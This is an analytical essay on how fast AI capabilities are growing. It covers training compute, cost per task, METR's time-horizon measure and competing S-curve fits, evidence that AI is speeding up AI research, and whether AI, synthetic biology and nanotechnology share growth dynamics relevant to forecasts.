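Training compute is the total number of calculations that go into building a model. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a doubling time of five to six months for training compute, or four- to fivefold growth a year. Over fourteen years, a six-month doubling time gives a 270-million-fold increase, and a five-month one gives a 13-billion-fold increase.

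Even if the computation a dollar buys grows as fast as under Moore's law, the amount developers have to spend on a new model grows roughly three- to fourfold every year.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. This apparently superexponential growth could occur even if the two largest companies each grew at a constant rate, because the faster-growing one would make up more of the total each year. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. If the faster company starts with 10% of their combined revenue and the slower one grows 3.5-fold a year, the combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the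 third. Neither company's rate can last, since revenue that quadruples every year grows about a thousandfold in five years.

### The price of a token and the price of a task

Developers have also learned to get the same ability from less computation. According to O'Neill and colleagues, the smallest model that can solve a given difficult problem has halved in size every three months, a 16-fold reduction each year. Smaller models need less computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) they read or write. They do not always cost less to build, because developers can train them for longer to make up for their size.

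Customers usually pay by the token, but what they want is a finished task. The two prices are related by

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

The table shows a made-up example.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Success rate | 25% | 50% |
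| Cost per completed task | $0.80 | $0.80 |

If the price per token falls by 90% but a newer model writes 10 times as many tokens, the cost of completing a task does not change. Models that reason step by step before answering can easily use that many more tokens.

Someone also has to check the work. If a programmer who earns $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking each attempt, a completed task costs about $41 with the older model and $21 with the newer one. Nearly all of that saving comes from the higher success rate, and free tokens would hardly lower the cost further.

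AI agents' success rates have risen quickly at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that the company's researchers gave them in March and 46% in October. Researchers therefore had to hand over about 2.2 tasks for each one completed in October, down from 4.3 in March. Total use still grew, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September.

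### METR's time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it is expected to complete half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent on every task, usually six times, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

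p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the time horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

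Unlike a percentage score, the horizon has no maximum, so it can grow exponentially as long as METR can find harder tasks. But METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The people METR times also start without background knowledge, so an employee who already knows the project would often be faster.

### How the choice of years sets the rate

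In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks, with a doubling time for each of three periods. The last column of the table shows what the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the most capable model in the new estimates, would become after two years of growth at each rate.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 70 hours |
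| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 250 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1,570 hours |

With a 40-hour working week, these forecasts range from less than two weeks of work to about nine months.

Even a small change in the starting date can affect the estimated doubling time. Two versions of GPT-4, released in March and November 2023, have nearly the same time horizon (3.5 and 3.6 minutes), while GPT-5, released in August 2025, has one of 214 minutes. The doubling time is 148 days if measured from the March version to GPT-5, and 109 days if measured from the November version.

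The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate. METR's earlier suite of 170 tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. The new suite lowered the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This steepened the trend and cut the doubling time to 131 days, which means a growth rate about 26% higher. METR describes the change as 20% faster progress, but that is roughly the reduction in doubling time. The 196-day figure did not change, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.

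A forecaster should prefer the recent rate if something lasting changed in 2024. One candidate is training models to reason, which OpenAI introduced that September with o1-preview. But if reasoning training gave a one-time boost, the 89-day rate will mislead forecasters, as the drift of DNA sequencing costs did after 2013. Poleg cites later METR fits with doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, so the longer-run rates have been fairly stable.

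### Running out of long tasks

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured how long humans take for only five of them. Evaluators need enough tasks that a model fails to estimate the task length at which it fails half the time. Once a model completes nearly every task, a few flawed tasks can move the estimate by many hours.

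*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented METR's next round of results in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in *The Information* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days, falls between METR's January estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. Growth has therefore continued, but this figure does not show that it has sped up.

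The new tests also include work that requires judgment, where the models did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check its answers, but this is much harder when good answers are difficult to define.

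### A straight line on another scale

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It estimates that the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. This score grows linearly while METR's time horizon grows exponentially, but both can describe the same progress.

Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points on the index goes with a doubling of the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. By this rule of thumb, fifteen points a year means three doublings a year, or one every four months. The index is much like the decibel scale, in that adding a fixed number of points corresponds to multiplying the time horizon by a fixed factor.

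Like the Celsius scale, the index has an arbitrary zero, so its percentage growth has no meaning. Its slope is still useful to a forecaster, because if the slope stays constant and the rule of thumb holds, the time horizon keeps growing exponentially.

Growth in the horizon can also be mistaken for equal growth in capability. O'Neill and colleagues extend a seven-month doubling to 2030 and conclude that AI will then be about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, but they have forecast only that it will complete tasks 5,000 times as long. By Naam's rule, the same advance is about 61 points on the Epoch index. Neither figure measures how much more useful the later model would be.

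### The case for an S-curve

In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They used 15 models, each the best of its time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The single sigmoid (logistic curve) they fitted has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, after which the yearly gains in minutes should shrink.

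They also proposed a model that separates the base model, which learns from text, from the reasoning that developers train into it afterwards:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here h is the time horizon and d is the release date. The base ability b and the reasoning ability r each follow a sigmoid, and r applies only to reasoning models. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each ability contributes. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Until about July 2026 this model gives much the same forecasts as METR's exponential, and then it levels off.

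Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version, in which k sigmoids are multiplied and reach their inflection points one after another, at equal intervals. Far below its inflection point, each sigmoid grows like e^x, so the product at first grows like e^(kx). The growth rate falls as each sigmoid levels off, and growth stops once the last one has. With two sigmoids, the growth rate halves after the first inflection point and falls towards zero after the second.

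The paper describes the middle stage as continued exponential growth, but by its own formula the percentage growth rate falls throughout that stage. METR's doubling times instead got shorter in the more recent periods, which means growth sped up. The fitted model can reproduce that acceleration only because it adds the effect of reasoning partway through the record.

The table shows how well five curves fit the horizons. The last column is the square root of the mean squared error.

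| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair. They fitted the single sigmoid to minimise this same error, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Squaring errors in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. A 10% error on a 160-minute horizon counts as 256, while a 100% error on a 5-minute horizon counts as 25. The table therefore mostly tests how well each curve fits the 2025 data.

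METR says it rejected a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and because small changes in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling, an identification problem that affects any S-curve in its early stages. Its explanation does not mention the paper.

Later data count against both proposed ceilings. The single sigmoid has its inflection point in mid-2025, when the best horizons were around 100 minutes. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so this one implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. Before the paper came out, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the original tasks, though with a range of 110 to 1,268 minutes.

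The two-part model allows more growth. In June 2026 its reasoning component is at half its ceiling and its base component is past half, so the horizon could at most quadruple. If we start from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes and apply METR's original seven-month doubling, the horizon in July 2026 is a little over six hours, and quadrupling that gives a ceiling of about 26 hours. A model that completes week-long tasks is well past that ceiling. Although the tasks have changed and the figure for GPT-6 Astra is second-hand, the predicted plateau has probably not arrived.

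The claim that base models had stopped improving has better support. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of its base models, a measure of how badly they predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that log-perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards, which is inconsistent with a single sigmoid for base ability. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. If the shape is real, Ge and colleagues correctly identified a pause but mistook it for the end of the curve. They accept that new breakthroughs could keep exponential growth going.

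### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI could raise its own growth rate by helping researchers develop better AI. The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave a METR team access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the main result, which is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's version of the Epoch index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If Naam's rule held for this index, the time horizon would be doubling in about half the time it used to.

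METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. He also reports that the estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

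The acceleration is also much easier to see in Anthropic's unreleased models. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors), someone looking only at public models could argue that progress was steady except for a single jump at Claude Mythos. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's faster pace came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

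Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help competitors speed up too, and accepted that secrecy makes METR's work harder to check.

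Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI would have to speed up researchers about tenfold to double the overall pace of AI progress. Models improve through more training compute and better software. If each contributed half of past progress and compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Improving software takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work nine times as fast. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine. She then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

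Anthropic staff who use its most capable internal model report being about 12 times as productive, which seems to agree with Cotra's result. That result depends heavily on her assumptions, though. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, software could improve three times as fast with researchers working only five times as fast. The staff reports are also weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

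Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. This would require better AI to speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down, which means p is above 1 in the feedback equation. In the chip industry, p was estimated at about 0.8. AI may be different because it can do the research itself, and METR saw no major bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further over the next year. But a single doubling of the pace is not enough to estimate p.

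### Progress on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organization. However, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

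Naam uses OpenAI's figures to argue that tests like METR's greatly exaggerate progress. He estimates an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have if it had followed METR's trend.

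How slowly the time horizon grew depends on the success rate one chooses. From March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on its four-to-eight-hour tasks. For each month, we can draw METR's logistic curve through the two success rates, placing each at the middle of its time range on a logarithmic scale.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
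|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row is a long extrapolation from two points, so its close match with Naam's figure may be partly luck. Still, the table suggests that both sides could be right. Agents have become much more likely to complete long tasks, while the length of task they complete reliably has hardly changed. The figures may also understate progress, because researchers hand over harder work as agents improve.

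Reliability also varies with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. High-level planning was still a minimal part of its agents' output in August.

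## Whether the three fields share growth dynamics

Synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI improve at different rates. Outside computer chips, nanotechnology has no record good enough to show whether it improves exponentially. All three fields depend on computers and on methods from chip making, so progress in one can help another, though some technologies in each field benefit much more than others.

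### Who grouped the fields, and why

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because he thought they were dangerous in the same way. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, worried that engineered organisms, microscopic "nanobots" and larger robots could all copy themselves and get out of control. He also thought that small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information.

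Neither of these reasons concerns improvement rates. Joy did expect computers to become a million times as powerful by 2030, which is equivalent to doubling in power every 18 months. He thought this power, combined with advances in genetics and the physical sciences, would let people redesign the world.

In 2002 Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, which grouped nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. They grouped these fields mainly because cells, materials and computer chips all have important structures at the nanometre scale, so tools that work at that scale could be useful in all of them. That is a good reason to expect the fields to share tools, but they could still progress at different rates.

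Ray Kurzweil came closer to making a claim about growth in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He used the same three fields as Joy, though by "robotics" he mainly meant human-level AI. He argued that a field starts to improve exponentially once it becomes an information technology. He and Joy did not arrive at their groupings independently, since Joy traced his worries to a 1998 conversation with Kurzweil.

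Consultants later turned the grouping into a business category. Deloitte's *Exponentials watch list* (2017) refers to a 2014 list, drawn up with faculty from Singularity University, that covered AI, robotics, cybersecurity and 3D printing. The performance of these technologies relative to cost and size was supposedly more than doubling every 12 to 18 months. The 2017 list had nano-engineered materials, energy storage, synthetic biology and quantum optimization. Deloitte chose these partly because they attracted investment, and expected them to affect businesses within two to five years. The report mentions nanomaterial products such as lubricants and sunscreen but gives no rate of improvement for nanomaterials. Its doubling times of four years for wind power and two years for solar are for installed capacity, which measures adoption rather than performance.

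### Four claims about shared growth

The claim that the three fields grow alike can mean that their growth has the same form, the same rate or the same cause, or that growth in one drives growth in another. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

To show that the three fields all improve exponentially, researchers would need long records for the main domains in each field, preferably domains chosen before anyone knew which had improved. A domain that stopped improving for a decade would count against the claim. Even if the claim were true, it would not distinguish these fields from others, because the prices of milk and ammonia have also fallen exponentially.

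A shared growth rate would require most domains in the three fields to improve at similar speeds on comparable metrics, but speeds differ widely even within synthetic biology. Sequencing became 67% cheaper each year at its fastest, while column-made oligos became about 6% cheaper each year. Comparing fields is even harder, because a doubling in the length of task an AI agent can complete has no equivalent in dollars per genome.

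If a common input, such as cheaper computing, set the pace in all three fields, they should speed up and slow down together, perhaps with a delay. They have not. Processor clock speeds levelled off between 2004 and 2007, but sequencing costs fell fastest between 2008 and 2013. The decline in sequencing costs then slowed, while the computation used to train AI models kept growing four- or fivefold a year.

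The three fields could still share a cause of growth, even if their rates differ greatly. In Basnet and Magee's model, every domain draws on the same pool of ideas but benefits to a different degree. If the pool's growth rate halved, every domain's rate should eventually halve too. That would be a good test, but it requires long records from many domains, and nanotechnology has almost no long records.

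Coupling means that progress in one field leads to progress in another. To confirm it, researchers would have to show that advances in the first predict advances in the second better than the second field's own past does. Finding an outside event that sped up only one of the fields would help even more, because it would let researchers rule out a common cause.

| Claim | Synthetic biology | Nanotechnology | AI |
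|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential form | roughly, for sequencing; gene prices have nearly levelled off | yes for chips, unknown elsewhere | yes so far, over a few years |
| Shared rate | no, rates differ widely within the field | no evidence outside chips | no, and its metrics are hard to compare |
| Same cause | partly: imaging and parallel chemistry | partly: smaller chip features | partly: more computation and better software |
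| Coupling | strong from computing to sequencing, weaker for engineered strains | strong from chip making to devices, weak for many materials | strong from chips |

### What patents show about spillovers

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, used 9.83 million US patents from 1836 to 2017 to test whether growth in one technology is linked to growth in others. They sorted the patents into about 650 domains and used citations to measure how much each domain relied on the others. Domains tended to grow quickly if the domains they cited grew quickly between 2000 and 2010. The correlation disappeared when the researchers redirected the citations to random domains, so a general rise in patenting cannot explain it.

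In their model, a domain's long-run growth depends on its own research effort and on the growth of the domains it cites:

gᵢ = αλᵢ + β Σⱼ Wᵢⱼgⱼ

Here gᵢ is the growth rate of knowledge in domain i, λᵢ is the growth rate of its research effort, and α is the percentage gain in new knowledge from 1% more effort. Wᵢⱼ is the share of domain i's citations that go to domain j, including citations to itself. β measures how strongly new knowledge depends on existing knowledge.

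Suppose research effort grows by 2% a year in one domain and 5% in another, and α and β are both 0.5. If each domain draws only on its own past work, knowledge also grows by 2% and 5%. If each splits its citations equally between the two, the rates become 2.75% and 4.25%. The faster domain slows because half of its citations now go to the slower-growing domain, which speeds up for the opposite reason. If effort in the slower domain then grows by 4% instead of 2%, the faster domain's rate rises to 4.75% with no change in its own effort.

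Links of this kind make growth rates more similar but not equal. If performance behaves like patenting, the wide gaps between the three fields' growth rates suggest that the links are weak or that technical differences outweigh them.

When the researchers fitted the model to the patent data, β was between 0.85 and 0.94, close to the value of 1 above which growth would keep accelerating on its own. Still, a domain's own research nearly always mattered more than research in any other single domain. In the estimates based on yearly growth, only five domains were exceptions, including multipurpose hand tools, which relied heavily on patents in diagnosis and surgery.

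The researchers also used data up to 2002 to forecast patenting from 2003 to 2017. Compared with forecasts based on each domain's own past, the network model reduced the average error by about 20 percentage points, for example from 60% of the actual number of patents to 40%. It improved the forecasts for 63% of domains and made them significantly worse for 18%. The reduction was 28 points when the model used the actual future growth of each domain's sources, which a real forecaster wouldn't know.

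This is good evidence that patenting in one domain helps to predict patenting in another. It is weaker evidence about improvement rates, because Pichler and colleagues did not measure cost or performance. Linked domains may also grow together because of an outside cause. For example, a boom in mobile phones would bring more patents on batteries, screens and antennas even if progress in one did not help the others.

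Daron Acemoglu, Ufuk Akcigit and William Kerr found a similar pattern in 1.8 million US patents in *Innovation Network* (2016). They used citations from 1975 to 1994 to map which fields each technology drew on, and patent growth in those fields predicted the technology's own patenting after 1995. But advances rarely had much effect on distant fields. Image analysis and DNA sequencing are probably close neighbours, since sequencing machines work by taking pictures. Language models and sunscreen particles probably are not, even though both count as exponential technologies.

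Technologies that build on one another also seem to have grown faster than the rest. In *Technology networks*, Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018) identified a group of patent classes that reinforce each other, each building on at least one other class in the group. At the start of their data, classes outside the group averaged half as many patent applications a year as those inside it. By 2011, they averaged only a tenth as many. However, large classes have more chances to form links, so their size may partly explain why they are in the group.

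Triulzi and colleagues found that patent centrality was the most reliable predictor of measured improvement rates. Centrality may also reflect spillovers. But Singh and colleagues note that other technologies may instead make wide use of a domain because it improves fast, which would make centrality a result of rapid improvement rather than its cause.

Progress in one technology can also make others cheaper, because producers buy inputs from each other. McNerney, Savoie and colleagues (2022), in *How production networks amplify economic growth*, found that prices tend to fall faster in industries with longer production chains, as improvements pass from one producer to the next. Suppose every producer cuts its own costs by 2% a year and spends half its budget on inputs from similar producers. Each producer's price then falls by 2% a year from its own progress and another 2% from cheaper inputs.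 A producer gains more from a supplier's progress if it spends more of its budget on that supplier, so cheaper chips help a data centre far more than a factory that grows yeast.

### Links between the three fields

Computers made modern sequencing possible. A laboratory that reads a human genome 30 times over in pieces of 150 bases gets about 600 million pieces, and only a computer can match that many to a reference genome. But cheaper computing cannot explain the whole fall in sequencing costs, which was about 150 times as large as Moore's law would predict. If analysing a genome still took as many calculations in 2022 as in 2001, and computing had followed Moore's law, the cost of analysis relative to sequencing would have risen about 150-fold. Better software will have reduced that increase, but computing could still become the bottleneck in sequencing.

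Chip making has helped synthetic biology more directly by allowing short DNA strands to be synthesized on silicon, but buyers of whole genes have benefited little. Biology has also helped nanotechnology. For example, using viruses made DNA origami much cheaper to produce.

Chip making and nanotechnology are linked partly by definition, since modern chips are nanotechnology. Deloitte explains that chemists can make things smaller than 10 nanometres, while ordinary machining stops at about the width of a hair, which is 80,000 to 100,000 nanometres. Chip makers developed ways to work between those scales, and in 2014 Intel shipped chips whose smallest features were fewer than 50 silicon atoms across. Other devices can use the same methods. But better lithography would do little for silver particles that kill bacteria in clothing, which don't need a finely patterned surface, or for the lubricant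 maker NanoMech, which uses off-the-shelf manufacturing equipment.

AI has the clearest link to chips. Lund and Safouhi expect exponential growth in computing power to produce exponential growth in AI capability. But even if computing gets cheaper at the pace of Moore's law, falling prices account for only a fifth to a quarter of the growth in training computation, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from higher spending, which chip makers' technical progress does not guarantee.

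Most of these links lead from computing to the other fields. AI may now be strengthening the links in the other direction by helping to design chips, proteins and materials, but the patent studies cannot show this because their data end in 2017 or earlier.

### The convergence argument

Lund and Safouhi also argue that a technology built from several exponential technologies can improve faster than any of them. This follows only if all the necessary parts improve exponentially, their gains multiply, and combining them creates no new obstacles. Popular accounts often treat the faster improvement as inevitable.

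Often one of the necessary technologies does not exist yet. *Exponential Life* includes among its examples respirocytes, proposed artificial red blood cells that would let a person stay underwater for up to four hours. Lund and Safouhi acknowledge that nobody can build a prototype without major advances in nanoscale fabrication. Better computers may help engineers design respirocytes, but engineers would still need a way to make them.

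The assumption that gains multiply is sometimes right. If a dollar buys twice as much computation and a better program needs half as much for the same job, the job costs a quarter as much. In other cases the costs of the parts add up, or the weakest part limits the whole system. The table shows how much the difference between these cases matters when one part's output per dollar improves by 40% a year and the other's by 5%.

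| How the parts combine | Improvement in the first year | Total after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Gains multiply | 47% | about 2,200-fold |
| Costs add up, with equal shares at the start | 20% | 5.3-fold |
| The slower part is a strict limit | 5% | 2.7-fold |

The whole improves faster than its fastest part only when gains multiply. Even then, growth is an ordinary exponential, at 47% every year, because the product of two exponentials is also exponential. When costs add up, the fast-improving part soon becomes so cheap that further progress in it hardly matters.

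A limit may also stay hidden for years. Suppose the part that improves by 40% a year starts with a tenth of the capacity of the part that improves by 5%. The faster-improving part is the bottleneck at first, so the whole system improves by 40% a year. After eight years the two parts have equal capacity, and from then on the system improves by only 5% a year. An observer in year seven would have a record of steady, rapid growth, even though that growth was about to end.

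Combining technologies can also make each of them harder to improve, because a change in one part may force changes in the others. In Basnet and Magee's formula, if each change affects three components instead of two, the improvement rate falls by a third.

A combination can be valuable even if it improves slowly. Lund and Safouhi describe printing a scaffold for an organ and seeding it with the patient's own cells, which would lower the risk of rejection. A faster printer would not make the cells grow faster, but patients would still benefit from an organ their bodies accepted. So convergence can be a good reason to expect new products without being a reason to expect faster exponential growth.

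### The case for and against grouping them

The three fields are worth studying together for practical reasons. Researchers in all of them use computers to search through far more designs than they could test by hand. Chip factories supply AI developers with processors and make silicon surfaces on which biologists can synthesize DNA. A breakthrough or a shortage in chip making could therefore affect several fields at once, and someone who studied each field separately might miss this.

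Joy's concern about common risks is also a reasonable basis for grouping the three fields, whether or not they grow in the same way. A regulator can ask whether each technology could spread by itself and whether a small group could misuse it, but the answers differ. Engineered microbes can already reproduce, while nobody has built a nanomachine that can. A finished AI model is easy to copy, but training a leading one takes far more than the knowledge that Joy thought would be enough.

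Grouping the three fields is a poor way to estimate improvement rates. Chips are nanotechnology's best example of exponential growth and also account for much of the hardware progress behind AI, so treating the two fields as independent examples counts some of the same progress twice. Without chips, nanotechnology would add almost no evidence of exponential growth.

The fields also have different bottlenecks. Synthetic biologists have to wait for cells to grow, builders of molecular machines need reactions that work reliably at a chosen spot, and AI developers struggle with tasks whose answers are hard to check. Faster computers would help with some of these more than others.

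Grouping technologies by the process that limits them would make more sense for studying growth than grouping them by field. Processors, image sensors and on-chip DNA synthesis all depend on patterned silicon, although they belong to different fields. Drug trials and the engineering of yeast strains both depend on how quickly living things grow or respond, and cheaper chips do not change that speed.

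## How grouping fields changes forecasts of transformative impact

Forecasters often group technologies to get a growth rate for one with little history of its own. If nanotechnology and computer chips are on the same list of exponential technologies, it may seem reasonable to assume that nanotechnology will improve as fast as chips have. That assumption can determine whether a forecaster expects a transformative impact (a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution) in a few decades or in more than a century.

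### Borrowing a growth rate

The table shows how much depends on the borrowed rate.

| Yearly improvement | Technology with a similar rate | Time to improve a thousandfold | Improvement after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | computer chips | 21 years | about 840-fold |
| 10% | solar panels | 72 years | 6.7-fold |
| 5% | enzyme methods (estimated from patents) | 142 years | 2.7-fold |

If a forecaster uses the chip rate of 40% a year for a technology that improves by 5% a year, the forecast will be about 300 times too high after twenty years. Averaging the two rates doesn't help much. The average, 22.5%, gives a thousandfold improvement in 34 years, but by then the fast technology would have improved about 93,000-fold and the slow one about fivefold.

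A few years of data would usually show when a growth rate borrowed from another field is wrong. After three years, a technology improving by 40% a year is 2.7 times as good as when it started, while one improving by 5% a year is 1.16 times as good, and few records are noisy enough to hide that difference. Forecasters therefore keep using borrowed rates longest where nobody collects prices, as in most of nanotechnology.

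### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group of past cases from which a forecaster takes a typical rate or outcome. A forecaster could group a new way of making proteins with exponential technologies, with all patented technologies, or with products whose costs have fallen. If it improved as fast as chips, it would improve a thousandfold in 21 years. That would take 40 years at the average of the patent estimates, 19% a year, and 99 years at the median rate for the 53 products with falling costs that Farmer and Lafond studied.

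The popular lists mostly contain technologies that had already improved quickly or were attracting investment when they were chosen, so they are a poor reference class for a new technology that has done neither.

Farmer and Lafond's method for solar panels partly groups them with other technologies, since it uses those technologies' pattern of forecast errors but not their rates of improvement.

A technology with only a few years of data may still need help with its rate. A standard statistical rule gives the weight that its own record should get:

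weight = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true rates in the reference class, and e is the standard error of the rate estimated from the technology's own data. The class average gets the remaining weight.

With five yearly changes and a typical shock of 0.15, e is about 0.067. If rates in the class vary by only 0.03, the technology's own record gets a weight of 17%, and the forecaster should rely mostly on the class. If they vary by 0.15, as they might in a class containing both chips and enzymes, the technology's own record gets 83%. A class is therefore less useful when its members improve at different rates, as "exponential technologies" do.

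Asking experts instead can also produce large errors. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

### From better technology to a bigger economy

Forecasting a technology's economic impact requires an accurate improvement rate, but also the size of the industry that uses it and the share of firms that adopt it. If a new process halves costs in an industry that makes up 4% of the economy, and firms with a quarter of the industry's output adopt it within ten years, the saving is 0.5% of the economy (½ × 4% × ¼). Spread over the decade, that adds about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth.

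Adoption often has to wait for other investments. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories gained little from electric motors until the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations. Owners first had to redesign buildings and machinery laid out around a central steam engine, and better motors alone would not have removed that delay.

The economist William Baumol described another obstacle in the 1960s. Playing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep buying both, the sector with slower productivity growth takes a growing share of spending, and the whole economy's growth rate moves towards that sector's.

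Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, express this idea with the formula

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest tasks limit total output. Jones and Tonetti call these tasks weak links.

The formula becomes much simpler when σ is 0.5. If tasks that account for a share s of costs produce G times as much, and the output of all other tasks stays the same, total output is multiplied by

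1 / (s/G + 1 − s)

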